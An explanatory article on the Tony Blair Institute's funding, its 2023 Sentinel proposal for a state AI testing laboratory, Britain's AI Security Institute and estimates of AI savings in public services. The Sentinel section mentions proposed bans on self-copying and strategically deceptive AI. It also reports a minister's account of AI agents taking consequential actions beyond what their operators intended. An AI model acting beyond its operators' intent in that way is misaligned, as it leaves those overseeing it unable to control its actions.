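# The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and its AI policy agenda

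## The institute, its income and the New National Purpose reports

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company in London that publishes policy research and advises governments in more than 40 countries. Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016 and is its executive chairman. Since 2023, TBI has been among the most active advocates in Britain of reorganising the state around artificial intelligence. Blair first made this case at length in a February 2023 report with William Hague, the Conservative leader of the opposition from 1997 to 2001.

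### Legal form and business model

Blair incorporated TBI on 1 December 2016 and merged the organisations he had built since leaving office into it. TBI's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018) list three of them: the Africa Governance Initiative, which advised African governments; the Tony Blair Faith Foundation, which worked on religious extremism; and Windrush Ventures, part of his commercial advisory business. Blair himself gave $8.8 million. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE TONY BLAIR FAITH FOUNDATION* records a modest income of £4.44 million for the charity in its last listed year, nearly all of it from donations.

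TBI is a company limited by guarantee, so instead of shareholders it has members, who promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Blair is the only member, so he holds all the votes that shareholders would have in an ordinary company. He takes no pay and gives TBI most of his working time, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). Catherine Rimmer, once his chief of staff, has been chief executive since 2016. Matteo Renzi and Sanna Marin, former prime ministers of Italy and Finland, serve as strategic counsellors.

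Many British think tanks are both companies and charities. The Institute for Government, which studies how government works, is one of them, so its *Governors' Annual Report for the Year to 31 March 2025* (2025) has to satisfy both the Companies Act and the Charities Act. TBI is not a charity, so it does not answer to the Charity Commission or have to keep within a charity's purposes.

The advisory business is based on the "delivery unit", a method from Blair's time in Downing Street. In 2001 he set up a small team under Michael Barber, an education adviser, to check whether departments were keeping the government's promises. The team took a short list of the prime minister's priorities, including hospital waiting times, and set a numerical target and a deadline for each. It plotted the expected progress towards each target, gathered new data, and reported to regular meetings where the prime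 minister questioned the responsible minister about any gap. If a department was stuck, the team went in to find out why. The Africa Governance Initiative began introducing this method to African governments in 2008, when, by TBI's account, no president's or prime minister's office on the continent had such a unit. TBI estimated that about half of African governments had one by 2021, but that figure doesn't measure how much public services improved.

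The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) has advisers who work inside the governments they serve, while Blair deals with the leader. Its *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2021* call this "leader-to-leader and shoulder-to-shoulder support". TBI's policy arm developed alongside this work. At first the institute rejected the label "think tank" for its British policy work, and its *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2018* (2019) state "We are not a think tank", preferring "non-partisan policy platform". After a strategic review, TBI organised all its work into two divisions, Government Advisory and Policy Futures, according to its *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2019* (2021).

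TBI publishes policy papers as other think tanks do, but it also has governments as clients, and some of its own people call it a "McKinsey for world leaders", according to UnHerd (2023). Advisers who have watched a digital identity scheme fail in one country can warn the next, and TBI's papers can draw on experience that a purely academic author lacks. But a TBI paper may also recommend the kind of reform that TBI's consultants are paid to carry out, a problem that a charity funded by research grants seldom has. Advice to a government is usually private, so an outsider cannot easily compare it with the papers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023) also describe a programme, the Tomorrow Partnership, that acts as a broker between client governments and technology companies.

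Companies can also buy membership in TBI's Global Network for Change, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, BP and Uber. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, published internal documents on the network. Fees start at $25,000 a year, and the benefits include networking around party conferences. *Tony’s minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) later cited one unnamed source who said that at least one company had paid £500,000. TBI said that it does not lobby for members and that nothing about the network was improper, but when asked, it did not say how much money the network brings in.

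### Growth and sources of income

The table combines TBI's accounts for successive years. TBI gave only the yearly change in turnover for 2021 and 2022, so the figures for 2020 to 2022 are calculated backwards from the 2023 total in its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024).

| Year | Turnover ($m) | Average staff | Countries | Surplus or deficit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
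| 2017 | 34.8 | 221 (September 2018) | more than 30 | – |
| 2018 | 45.2 | 213 | – | +3.5 |
| 2019 | 46.3 | 231 | – | −0.5 |
| 2020 | about 45.5 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | about 81.2 | 337 | – | +17.0 |
| 2022 | about 121.2 | 514 | nearly 30 | +16.8 |
| 2023 | 145.3 | 719 | 36 | −2.2 |
| 2024 | 161.3 | 786 | more than 40 | −4.3 |

Turnover was flat for three years and then more than tripled in the next four. Costs have lately risen faster than income. In 2023 operating expenses rose by 60 per cent and turnover by 20 per cent. The accounts for 2024, which TBI published in October 2025, were still the latest when Amin and Geoghegan wrote in late September 2026. TBI counted 874 employees at the end of 2023 and "around 900" during 2024, but its average for 2024 is 786, so the larger numbers may include people the average leaves out.

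No other British think tank is close to this size. The New Statesman compared TBI's turnover of $145.3 million in 2023 with the incomes of Policy Exchange, on the right, and the Institute for Public Policy Research, on the left, which were £4.3 million each in 2023–24. At the exchange rate of the time, TBI's turnover was about £117 million, or 27 times the income of either. But this comparison overstates the size of TBI's policy arm, because most of TBI's projects are advisory work abroad. A fairer comparison would use the budget of the policy division alone, which TBI's published summaries do not give.

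Those summaries also do not divide turnover between government contracts and donations. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, reported that most of the 2022 income came from advising foreign governments, and TBI itself attributed its growth in 2021 largely to demand for advice. But the New Statesman reported that the foundation of Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged at least £257 million (roughly $330 million) since 2021. TBI's total turnover from 2021 to 2024 was about $509 million. Some of the pledged money may be for later years, so the donations' share of turnover cannot be calculated from these figures, but donations on that scale cannot have been a small supplement to fees. The two kinds of income are also hard to separate. TBI's work for African governments has included programmes with the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID,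 so the government receiving the advice does not always pay for it.

### The turn to technology

Technology was a minor theme at the start. TBI's first stated aim was to make globalisation "work for the many, not the few", and its early accounts focus on extremism, the Middle East and populism. It set up a Technology and Public Policy team in 2019. *The Way of the Future*, a manifesto on British science that TBI wrote with The Entrepreneurs Network, contained some of TBI's later proposals. According to TechRound, its ten ideas included less bureaucracy in science funding and a new research centre for fast-developing fields.

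The pandemic pushed the consultancy the same way. TBI helped African governments adopt a health-records system that Oracle supplied free, and in 2021 it opened a hub in San Francisco. It offered technology-related help to 20 per cent of its client countries in 2020, 84 per cent in 2022 and, with more countries on its list, 62 per cent in 2023. In Britain, Blair publicly called for giving as many people as possible a first vaccine dose before holding back stock for second doses, and the government later did so. TBI counts this among the recommendations ministers adopted, though the government's scientific advisers were weighing the same question. In June 2022 TBI launched the Future of Britain initiative, a programme of domestic policy work that produced the report with Hague eight months later.

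### The February 2023 report

Blair and Hague (2023) open *A New National Purpose* with Britain's decline. Productivity had barely grown for almost 15 years and real incomes were flat or falling, while taxes rose to pay for public services that were getting worse. They then say that other countries were pulling ahead in technology. Technology firms made up less than 5 per cent of the value of Britain's listed companies, against 11 per cent in Germany and almost a third in the United States. Britain had 1.3 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. Foreign investors accounted for 44 per cent of the sales and flotations of British technology companies between 2011 and 2021. The best-known example is DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought.

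The supercomputer figure is harder to dismiss than the stock-market share. The share depends partly on where companies choose to list, and it excludes a firm that has been sold to an American buyer even if its engineers stay in London. Blair and Hague concluded from the supercomputer figure that university groups could no longer work at the frontier of AI, and that the state lacked the expertise to oversee the companies that could.

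Their remedy is the "strategic state", a government that makes science and technology its first priority and reorganises itself to use them. They expected such a state to be smaller than today's and to need different skills. Their model was the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which in their view succeeded because ministers exempted it from normal government processes. They concluded that government should provide long-term money, put experts in charge, keep teams flat, give fewer people a veto, and audit less. One success in an emergency is weak evidence for such general rules. The taskforce had a single measurable goal and a Treasury willing to pay almost anything. In the same months, departments bought protective equipment outside normal tendering, and the government later wrote off billions of pounds' worth of it.

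The main proposals were these:

- **The centre of government.** A new strategy and delivery unit for science and technology, with the prime minister's full authority behind it, would devise reforms and clear obstacles. This is the delivery unit again, now with a say in choosing the goals as well as in chasing them. Blair and Hague also wanted the people who advise and decide to be experts in their subject, which they thought the civil service and the ministerial system did not produce.
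- **Research bodies.** Public spending on research would rise until Britain led comparable countries within five years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new state funder of high-risk research, would grow greatly, and new laboratories would join science to engineering. Blair and Hague blamed the Treasury for "policymaking by accountant" and wanted it to stop monitoring research bodies in detail. Times Higher Education, in *End Treasury meddling and restructure UKRI, say Blair and Hague* (2023), also reported a plan to restructure UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for most public research funding.
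- **Procurement.** An Advanced Procurement Agency would look for places where new technology could improve a public service, buy promising products, and manage their testing and use. The idea answers a familiar problem: an official who buys something untried takes the blame if it fails and gets little credit if it works.
- **Infrastructure for AI.** The state would lead the development of its own general-purpose AI systems, with the supercomputers to run them. It would also connect health data across the NHS, issue a digital identity to citizens, and treat public data as a competitive asset.

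Other chapters covered pension funds, planning permission and university spin-out companies. James Phillips, who contributed to the report, wrote in *S&T* that the recommendations depend on one another and form a package. On this view, a government that adopted only a few of them would get less than a proportionate share of the benefit. This also makes the programme hard to test, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on the missing parts.

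Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) two weeks before the report came out. The report therefore cannot have caused the department's creation, although the new department fitted its argument well.

### Two former rivals and one programme

Much of the attention went to the names on the cover, Blair and Hague, who had once faced each other every week at prime minister's questions. Phillips and Tom Westgarth, another member of the team, both compared the joint report to one by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Both had an interest in its success, but cross-party support does have practical value, because laboratories and computing centres take longer to build than a parliament lasts, and researchers will not move for a programme that the next government may cancel. Blair and Hague wrote that they wanted a consensus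 able to "survive any change of government". An election was due within two years and Labour was well ahead in the polls, so a paper that Conservative ministers could use at once and Labour could inherit was more useful than a partisan one. The agreement had limits, since neither man held office or could bind his party, and the two front benches were already fairly close on the subject. It also left hard choices, such as where the money for research should come from, to others.

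The title became that of a series, and later reports took up particular fields:

- *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (June 2023) proposed, among much else, a national laboratory for advanced AI under the placeholder name Sentinel.
- *Leading the Biotech Revolution* applied the argument to biotechnology, which the first report had named with AI and climate technology as one of the three fields that would shape the future.
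- *Harnessing Data for Health* (2024) proposed a state-controlled body to bring NHS data together and manage researchers' and companies' access to it.
- *Accelerating UK Science in the Age of AI* (February 2025) returned to research, now on the premise that AI was changing how scientists work. It called for a visa to draw outstanding researchers to Britain and for reform of UKRI, two years after the first report had asked for the funder's restructuring.

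## From the 2023 plan for a state AI laboratory to the 2026 plan for AI testing

The main proposal in Blair and Hague's June 2023 report on AI was Sentinel, a state laboratory that would test the most advanced systems and find ways to control them. Five months later Britain opened a state institute that does much of that testing. TBI has since dropped or softened several of Sentinel's most ambitious features, and it now places more emphasis on a market of independent testers.

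### The argument for a public laboratory

Blair and Hague wrote that many AI companies had behaved responsibly so far, but that companies in a race would not make safety their priority, and the winner might become more powerful than the state. They argued that someone outside the companies therefore had to set limits. But a government cannot regulate what it can neither understand nor predict, and the British government's advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines.

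Blair and Hague say of AI that "regulation is research; research is regulation". Most regulators can rely on settled knowledge, as a bridge inspector relies on knowing how steel fails. AI has no comparable theory, and researchers keep finding new abilities in existing models, so whoever writes the rules has to run experiments at the same time.

That last step is the weakest. A rule against dangerous capabilities is useless without a test for them, so a regulator needs good researchers close by, but research and regulation could still belong to separate bodies, as TBI argued a year later. The plan also relied heavily on companies whose incentives Blair and Hague distrusted. Ministers were to give priority to advice from leading technology firms, whose experts would spend year-long "tours of duty" in government under a code of conduct that was not to be onerous. Blair and Hague expected public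 research to produce advisers without such conflicts of interest, but that would take years.

### How Sentinel would have worked

Sentinel's first objective was to develop ways to examine advanced AI systems for danger and contain them, and to devise regulation alongside this work. Its staff would decide which tests to publish and which to keep secret, since a model trained on a published test may pass it without being safe. The second objective was to keep Britain's and its partners' understanding of AI close to the state of the art, so that governments had an adviser they could trust. Sentinel was to study the frontier and advance it only if safety improved too. Finally, it would fund alternatives to large language models. Blair and Hague feared that companies would pursue whatever sold best, and wanted public money for algorithms whose workings people could inspect.

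They set four conditions and thought Sentinel would probably fail if the government broke any of them:

- It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to strike deals with companies quickly. Blair and Hague named no budget, but they noted that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, mainly on salaries and computing. They thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally.
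- It needed freedoms like those of ARIA, the high-risk research agency, and the ability to recruit top technical staff.
- A technical expert, such as the head of a leading company laboratory, had to run it.
- Its information security had to be strong enough to keep dangerous models away from hostile actors and to contain the models themselves.

Companies might at first volunteer their code and other model details. If enough countries agreed, the law could require this disclosure, and firms above a certain size might have to join. Member governments could also require a Sentinel evaluation before any company supplied them with a very capable model.

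Blair and Hague compared the laboratory, Sentinel, to CERN, the European particle-physics centre, where countries share machines that few could afford alone. They also wanted it to become the "brain" of an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Britain would start alone and invite allies to join, and within five years Sentinel was to perform the international regulatory function itself. The plan combined two very different models. CERN's members cooperate on open science, while IAEA inspectors use authority granted by treaties to examine governments that may have something to hide.

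Some of the report's proposals look cautious today. Sentinel was to assess whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down". Blair and Hague also asked the government to discuss international bans on AI that copies itself, deceives strategically, impersonates real people without permission or helps to create biological weapons. They warned in particular that the most capable forms of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, "may ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop.

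Companies now sell such agents widely. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own testers. The incidents support the worry about control, but they do not show that a ban would have been enforceable. Blair and Hague had suggested only that governments consider one.

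To pay for Sentinel, Blair and Hague wanted to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They argued that it had failed to keep Britain at the forefront of AI. They blamed this only partly on lack of money, because the Montreal institute Mila and the open-source group EleutherAI had made much progress on fairly low budgets. The Turing would keep its work on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects and systems. Its director, Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions and that its comments were "ill-informed". He defended the Turing's applied work with industry and public bodies and asked for significant new investment. Blair and Hague had not attacked the applied work, and Smith left their complaint about frontier research largely unanswered.

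### What Britain built

Rishi Sunak's government had already set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a Lords committee called the repeated renaming "curious". In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

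| | Sentinel (2023 proposal) | AISI (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test, understand and control advanced AI; fund safer designs | Test advanced models and research serious risks, mainly to security |
| Money | No figure; DeepMind's £1 billion a year for comparison | £400 million until the end of the decade (2024 figure) |
| Technical leadership | An expert such as the head of a frontier laboratory | A technology investor as first chair; strong technical recruits |
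| Access to models | Voluntary, then compulsory if countries agreed | Voluntary |
| International membership | One laboratory that other countries could join | Similar but separate bodies in 10 other countries |
| Regulatory role | Adviser to regulators, then an international regulator | None |

AISI most resembles the laboratory planned in 2023 in its daily work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting talented engineers into government for less pay than companies offer. Several other national institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. AISI's first chair, Ian Hogarth, was an entrepreneur and investor who had never run a frontier laboratory.

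AISI has much less money than Blair and Hague had in mind. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) gives its funding as £400 million, which is very roughly £60 million a year. DeepMind's budget was always a high benchmark for AISI, because testing models costs far less than building them. AISI's standing abroad suggests that Blair and Hague were wrong to think that only a laboratory on DeepMind's scale could matter.

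AISI's lack of legal powers has proved a more serious weakness. By 2024 a Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not test some companies' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The next government committed to binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and said it would consult on them shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) promised the consultation "in due course".

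Voluntary cooperation worked well for a time. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said in a parliamentary debate in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to engage with every frontier company before deployment. In September, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that it could no longer rely on that access.

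MPs set out the wider problem that November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised AISI's expertise but found ten gaps in the British framework. For example, the state cannot compel access to models, require companies to report incidents, or halt a deployment. Voluntary cooperation also provides no way to resolve disagreements between AISI and a company about whether a model is safe.

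In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless rejected compulsory independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain adopted such rules alone, it might be cut off from technology developed overseas. The September episode supports both sides, because voluntary access can end within a day, but a British law cannot force an American company to offer its model in Britain. Sentinel would have had the same difficulty, since Blair and Hague made compulsory access depend on international agreement.

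### What the institute can claim

The Taskforce was about two months old when the June report appeared, so the report cannot have led to it. Blair and Hague praised the government for setting up the Taskforce and asked for it to have more money, more legal freedom and protection from Treasury procedures. Their February report, which called for state-led AI systems, came before the Taskforce and may have had some influence. But ministers were also reacting to ChatGPT and had their own review of Britain's computing capacity, which finished in March.

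The case that TBI influenced AISI is a little stronger, because the government founded AISI five months after the June report. But AISI grew out of the Taskforce, and it most resembles Sentinel in testing models, which did not require a new national laboratory of the kind TBI planned. Sentinel's most distinctive feature was its combination of a shared international laboratory, a future regulator and a replacement for the Turing's AI work, which Britain did not build. On this evidence, TBI endorsed the Taskforce and amplified the case for state expertise in AI, and it may have helped make a testing institute easier to propose.

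Four other requests in the report had mixed results. The largest was for ten times the planned increase in computing power. Blair and Hague wanted the national research resource to have 30,000 AI chips instead of the planned 3,000. They also wanted an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. Neither came on that timetable. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine that opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 chips. Keir Starmer's government shelved the planned exascale computer in Edinburgh in 2024 and revived it the following year. Britain had committed £1 billion to computing by July 2025, according to Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025), but TBI still called the country's AI infrastructure inadequate.

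Blair and Hague also asked that the head of the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister. In its article on the report, Times Higher Education wrote that the Taskforce already did so, which makes the request look more like support for an existing arrangement than a new idea. They also wanted the government to close the AI Council, an advisory committee of outside experts, and it did so in 2023. Ministers were by then building up the Taskforce, so they had their own reason to close the older body.

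ARIA did not get the £2 billion a year that Blair and Hague wanted for it over the next parliament. The government had founded the agency with £800 million for its first several years, and its annual budget has since stayed in the hundreds of millions. The requests that succeeded were cheap changes to how government was organised, and the expensive ones fared worse.

### Separating research from regulation

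By September 2024 the new Labour government was drafting an AI bill, and TBI brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to write a joint position paper on it. The group wanted Parliament to make AISI a legally independent body with limited political control. They cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that lost effectiveness because it never became independent as planned.

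The 2026 paper also said that AISI "should not become a regulator". It argued that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that they would be less open with an organisation that could punish them. AISI would improve the science of testing, help to set international standards and support outside assessors, while developers remained responsible for the safety of their products. This was a change from 2023, when the institute wanted Sentinel to grow into a regulator. The paper allowed for a separate regulator for frontier AI, though its contributors disagreed about how soon one was needed.

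TBI and its partners supported binding duties on the largest developers to manage risks and report on them, based on voluntary promises that 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year. Officials and expert bodies would settle the details, including access to models, so that the rules could change with the technology. TBI and its partners opposed tighter restrictions because they judged that existing systems posed only limited cyber and biological risks. That judgement quickly became outdated. Narayan reported that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

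The government adopted little of what TBI proposed. By November 2026 there was still no law on frontier AI, and AISI still depended on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. TBI had also cautioned against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security. Five months after that warning, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute.

### Open models and a market for testing

In 2023 Blair and Hague thought Britain risked irrelevance without a public AI laboratory close to the frontier. By mid-2025 TBI was advising the country to lead in using AI and leave the race to train frontier models to the United States, China and the Gulf states, according to MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training*. *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, a TBI commentary from March 2026, justified this advice by arguing that Britain cannot match the leaders' scale and capital. It called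 instead for a national laboratory for open-source AI, which outside developers can use and adapt.

Both proposals are for national laboratories, but Sentinel would have examined other people's most powerful systems to make them safer, while the open-source laboratory is meant to give Britain influence over the tools that others build on. The newer proposal therefore belongs more to industrial and foreign policy than to safety. Blair and Hague suggested something similar elsewhere in the 2023 report, a publicly funded open language model for researchers, but noted that open models help criminals as well as start-ups. That problem has grown as models have become more capable, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps.

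TBI's main proposal for making AI safe is now AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) described assurance as involving accredited testers, professional qualifications, certificates and clear lines of responsibility when a system fails. Assurance would cover the AI used in hiring, health care, welfare and policing, much of which has nothing to do with superintelligence. TBI expects companies to compete on safety because trustworthy products will win customers, whereas in 2023 Blair and Hague treated competition as the reason safety came second.

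The 2023 report had already proposed using public contracts and Sentinel's expertise to start an assurance market, and the UK government began encouraging the sector in 2021, according to its *Introduction to AI assurance*. In the 2023 plan, assurance was a by-product of Sentinel, but in September 2026 TBI published a separate paper on it, *AI-Assurance Ecosystems*. The summary on TBI's *Insights* page presents assurance as a source of both trust and economic growth.

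TBI published its September reports with a warning against giving in to the "techlash", the public backlash against AI. In *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, Koopman (2026) reported TBI's view that countries could lose growth and security by "doing less". That month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed calls to "pace" frontier development. TBI was arguing chiefly against slower adoption, so it did not directly contradict the 2023 idea of a coordinated slowdown in capabilities, but its emphasis had changed considerably. In July it had written that frontier development would continue whatever any one country decided, and that bans on new data centres would send investment elsewhere without resolving the concerns behind them.

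Its main historical example was nuclear power. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened the public, politicians overreacted, and the industry stagnated for decades. In 2023 Blair and Hague had cited the nuclear inspectorate as a model for controlling AI, but in the later argument the nuclear industry is a warning against too much restraint. The example can also support strict rules, because if accidents caused the backlash, preventing a first serious AI accident may be the best way to protect the AI industry.

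Throughout these changes, TBI has held that a state needs expertise more than new laws. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to have lighter regulation than the European Union and a technically skilled regulator, and in 2026 TBI was still asking for "a more capable state, not simply new regulation". An assurance market would add to that expertise and could supply some of the independent checks on safety claims that MPs found missing. But testers need access to the models, and testers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. A tester can refuse to certify a dangerous model, but Parliament would have to create the power to keep it off the market.

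## AI in public services and the Starmer government, 2024 to 2026

Six weeks before the July 2024 general election, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) shifted its focus from controlling advanced AI to using it in government. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), written with the British AI company Faculty, proposed rebuilding the state's everyday work around the technology. Labour won the election, and Keir Starmer's ministers took up much of this agenda, with people from TBI working on parts of it.

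### A model of government for 2030

TBI and Faculty describe a "doom loop" in public services. These services rely on labour, so they cost more as wages rise elsewhere. Governments respond by holding down pay and delaying investment, so good staff leave and backlogs grow. AI could break the loop by taking over repetitive work.

By 2030 every citizen could have a digital public assistant, reached by app, voice or kiosk. It would check the records that departments already hold and tell people which services they qualify for before they apply, eliminating most forms. In harder cases it could read scanned documents, ask follow-up questions and represent the citizen in conversations with officials. To protect privacy, departments would exchange answers instead of records. For example, one could confirm that a person is over 65 without revealing the date of birth. People could opt out of automated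 decisions, but their cases would have "a different standard of waiting times", so the choice would not be entirely free if it meant waiting weeks longer.

TBI and Faculty proposed introducing AI co-workers for officials in three stages. A new system would first act as a "shadow", deciding each case separately from an official. Once it had proved accurate, it would become a "helper", making suggestions for an official to approve or send for review. A mature "co-worker" would decide most cases alone, and officials would check a random 10 per cent. TBI and Faculty also wanted a named official to be accountable for every decision, though it is hard to see what this would mean for the 90 per cent of cases that no official had checked.

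The proposed National Policy Twin would give ministers a shared computer model combining government data, forecasts and existing rules. Policymakers could compare hundreds or thousands of options instead of four or five, and the Treasury and the spending departments would work from the same assumptions. That would save time when they disagree about facts. But many of their disagreements are about judgements, such as how people will respond to a cut in benefits, and a shared model would have to include one side's judgement as an assumption.

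To carry out its proposals, TBI wanted an "AI Mission Control" in 10 Downing Street with a chief executive reporting to the prime minister. It wanted the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, to be responsible for digital reform. TBI also asked the National Audit Office, which checks the government's spending, to accept that some projects would fail.

TBI and Faculty wrote that better sorting of cases could clear the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, within ten months for less than £100,000. That sum covers only the computing, at about 10 pence a case, and leaves out the cost of building the system, connecting it to the department's records and checking that it treats claimants fairly. Faculty also supplied some of the evidence on how well existing tools work, and it sells such tools to government.

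### How TBI reached £40 billion a year

The May paper's headline saving of £40 billion a year rests on an estimate by a government unit, the Central Digital and Data Office, that AI could replace at least a third of routine tasks. TBI and Faculty valued this at £58 billion a year, roughly a third of the public sector's £176 billion pay bill outside local government. They phased the gain in between 2025 and 2029, which gave a five-year total of £199.7 billion, against costs of £9.2 billion. They described the £40 billion as the annual saving after costs, but it is the five-year total divided by five before costs, and the net figure is about £38 billion. A bigger weakness is that they applied an estimate for routine tasks to the entire £176 billion, which also pays for non-routine work.

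The Tony Blair Institute published a more careful estimate, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, in July 2024, five days after the election. The paper used O*NET, an American database that breaks nearly 1,000 occupations into 19,281 tasks, and had GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, rate the tasks. GPT-4 had difficulty judging some sample tasks unaided, so the researchers first had it classify each task by features that affect whether AI can do it, then gave it a second prompt that included an initial verdict based on those features. The researchers used British labour-force data to link the ratings to public-sector workers.

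On these ratings, AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of working time, equivalent to £48 billion of the £240 billion pay bill. But TBI excluded 2.3 million workers in jobs with severe shortages, including doctors, nurses and science teachers, because it assumed they would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime. This reduced the saving to £41 billion, about a sixth of the pay bill, or £37 billion after long-run costs of £4 billion a year.

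TBI's May and July estimates included similar annual savings but very different five-year totals. In May, TBI estimated savings of nearly £200 billion over five years. In July, it put the cumulative net saving over the same period at only £15 billion, because it assumed an ambitious rollout that would take two parliaments and be only partly complete after five years. It expected net savings to reach £10 billion a year by the end of the first parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the second.

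The time AI saves will save the government money only if it employs fewer people. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI)'s *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, a companion paper, put the reduction at half a million posts in each of the two parliaments. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported a total of around 1.15 million lost jobs. Ministers could instead spend the gain on more frontline staff, as TBI pointed out, but then the pay bill would not fall.

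### The dispute over the method

In 404 Media's article *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, ridiculed the use of GPT-4, comparing it to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. She argued that prompting the model in two ways could not turn generated text into sound evidence.

TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results", according to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024). It had written rules for classifying tasks, tried them on about 200 examples, and compared the output with expert assessments and published experiments before applying the rules to the whole database. TBI described this as training the model, though it changed only the instructions. In the full paper, TBI also defended GPT-4 as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd",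 since its training data reflect a great deal of human knowledge. TBI compared its estimated time savings for management analysts (24.7 per cent) and project managers (19.5 per cent) with the results of an experiment on similar work, and found them very close.

These checks partly answer Bender's objection by making the ratings plausible for office tasks such as writing and analysis, which researchers had already studied. They provide much less support for the ratings of work done by prison officers or care assistants, and they don't show whether a department that saves an hour here and there can manage with fewer people.

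Similar methods have since become more accepted. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), a team that included a DSIT official, used a language model to score 1.5 million tasks taken from civil-service job adverts. British adverts are a better starting point than American job descriptions, but the scores measure how exposed a job is to AI, not money saved. TBI went further with its own database, mapping the work of one council and finding £30 million a year in possible gains, which it scaled up to £8 billion for England and Wales, as UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reported.

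Measured savings have been smaller so far. According to Microsoft, a civil-service trial of its Copilot assistant, with some 20,000 participants, saved the equivalent of a year's work by 1,130 people. That is about 6 per cent of the participants' time. The trial does not refute TBI's estimate of 20 per cent, which assumed many more tools than one office assistant. But most of the predicted saving still has to come from systems that were not in the trial.

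### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Shortly after the election, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, to plan how Britain could build an AI industry and spread the use of AI. Clifford's plan was published on 13 January 2025 and made 50 recommendations. The government accepted all of them, with slight reservations about two, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025).

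TBI and Clifford both wanted more computing power. TBI had repeated its 2023 request for 30,000 AI chips, while Clifford wanted public computing capacity to grow twentyfold by 2030. Clifford also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning permission and power more easily, and a body to support British AI companies, as techUK's *The UK's AI moment* summarises. For TBI in 2024, "sovereign" AI had mainly meant models for the state's own use, including one trained for national security, whereas Clifford used the idea for industrial policy. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* says that Britain must "lead in both building and using AI", but TBI was soon advising the country to concentrate on using it.

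TBI and Clifford both wanted more access to public data, but for different users. TBI was mainly concerned that departments could not read one another's records, so it wanted every government system to have a documented way for other systems to connect to it. Clifford focused more on opening valuable datasets to researchers and companies through the National Data Library, which Labour had promised in its manifesto.

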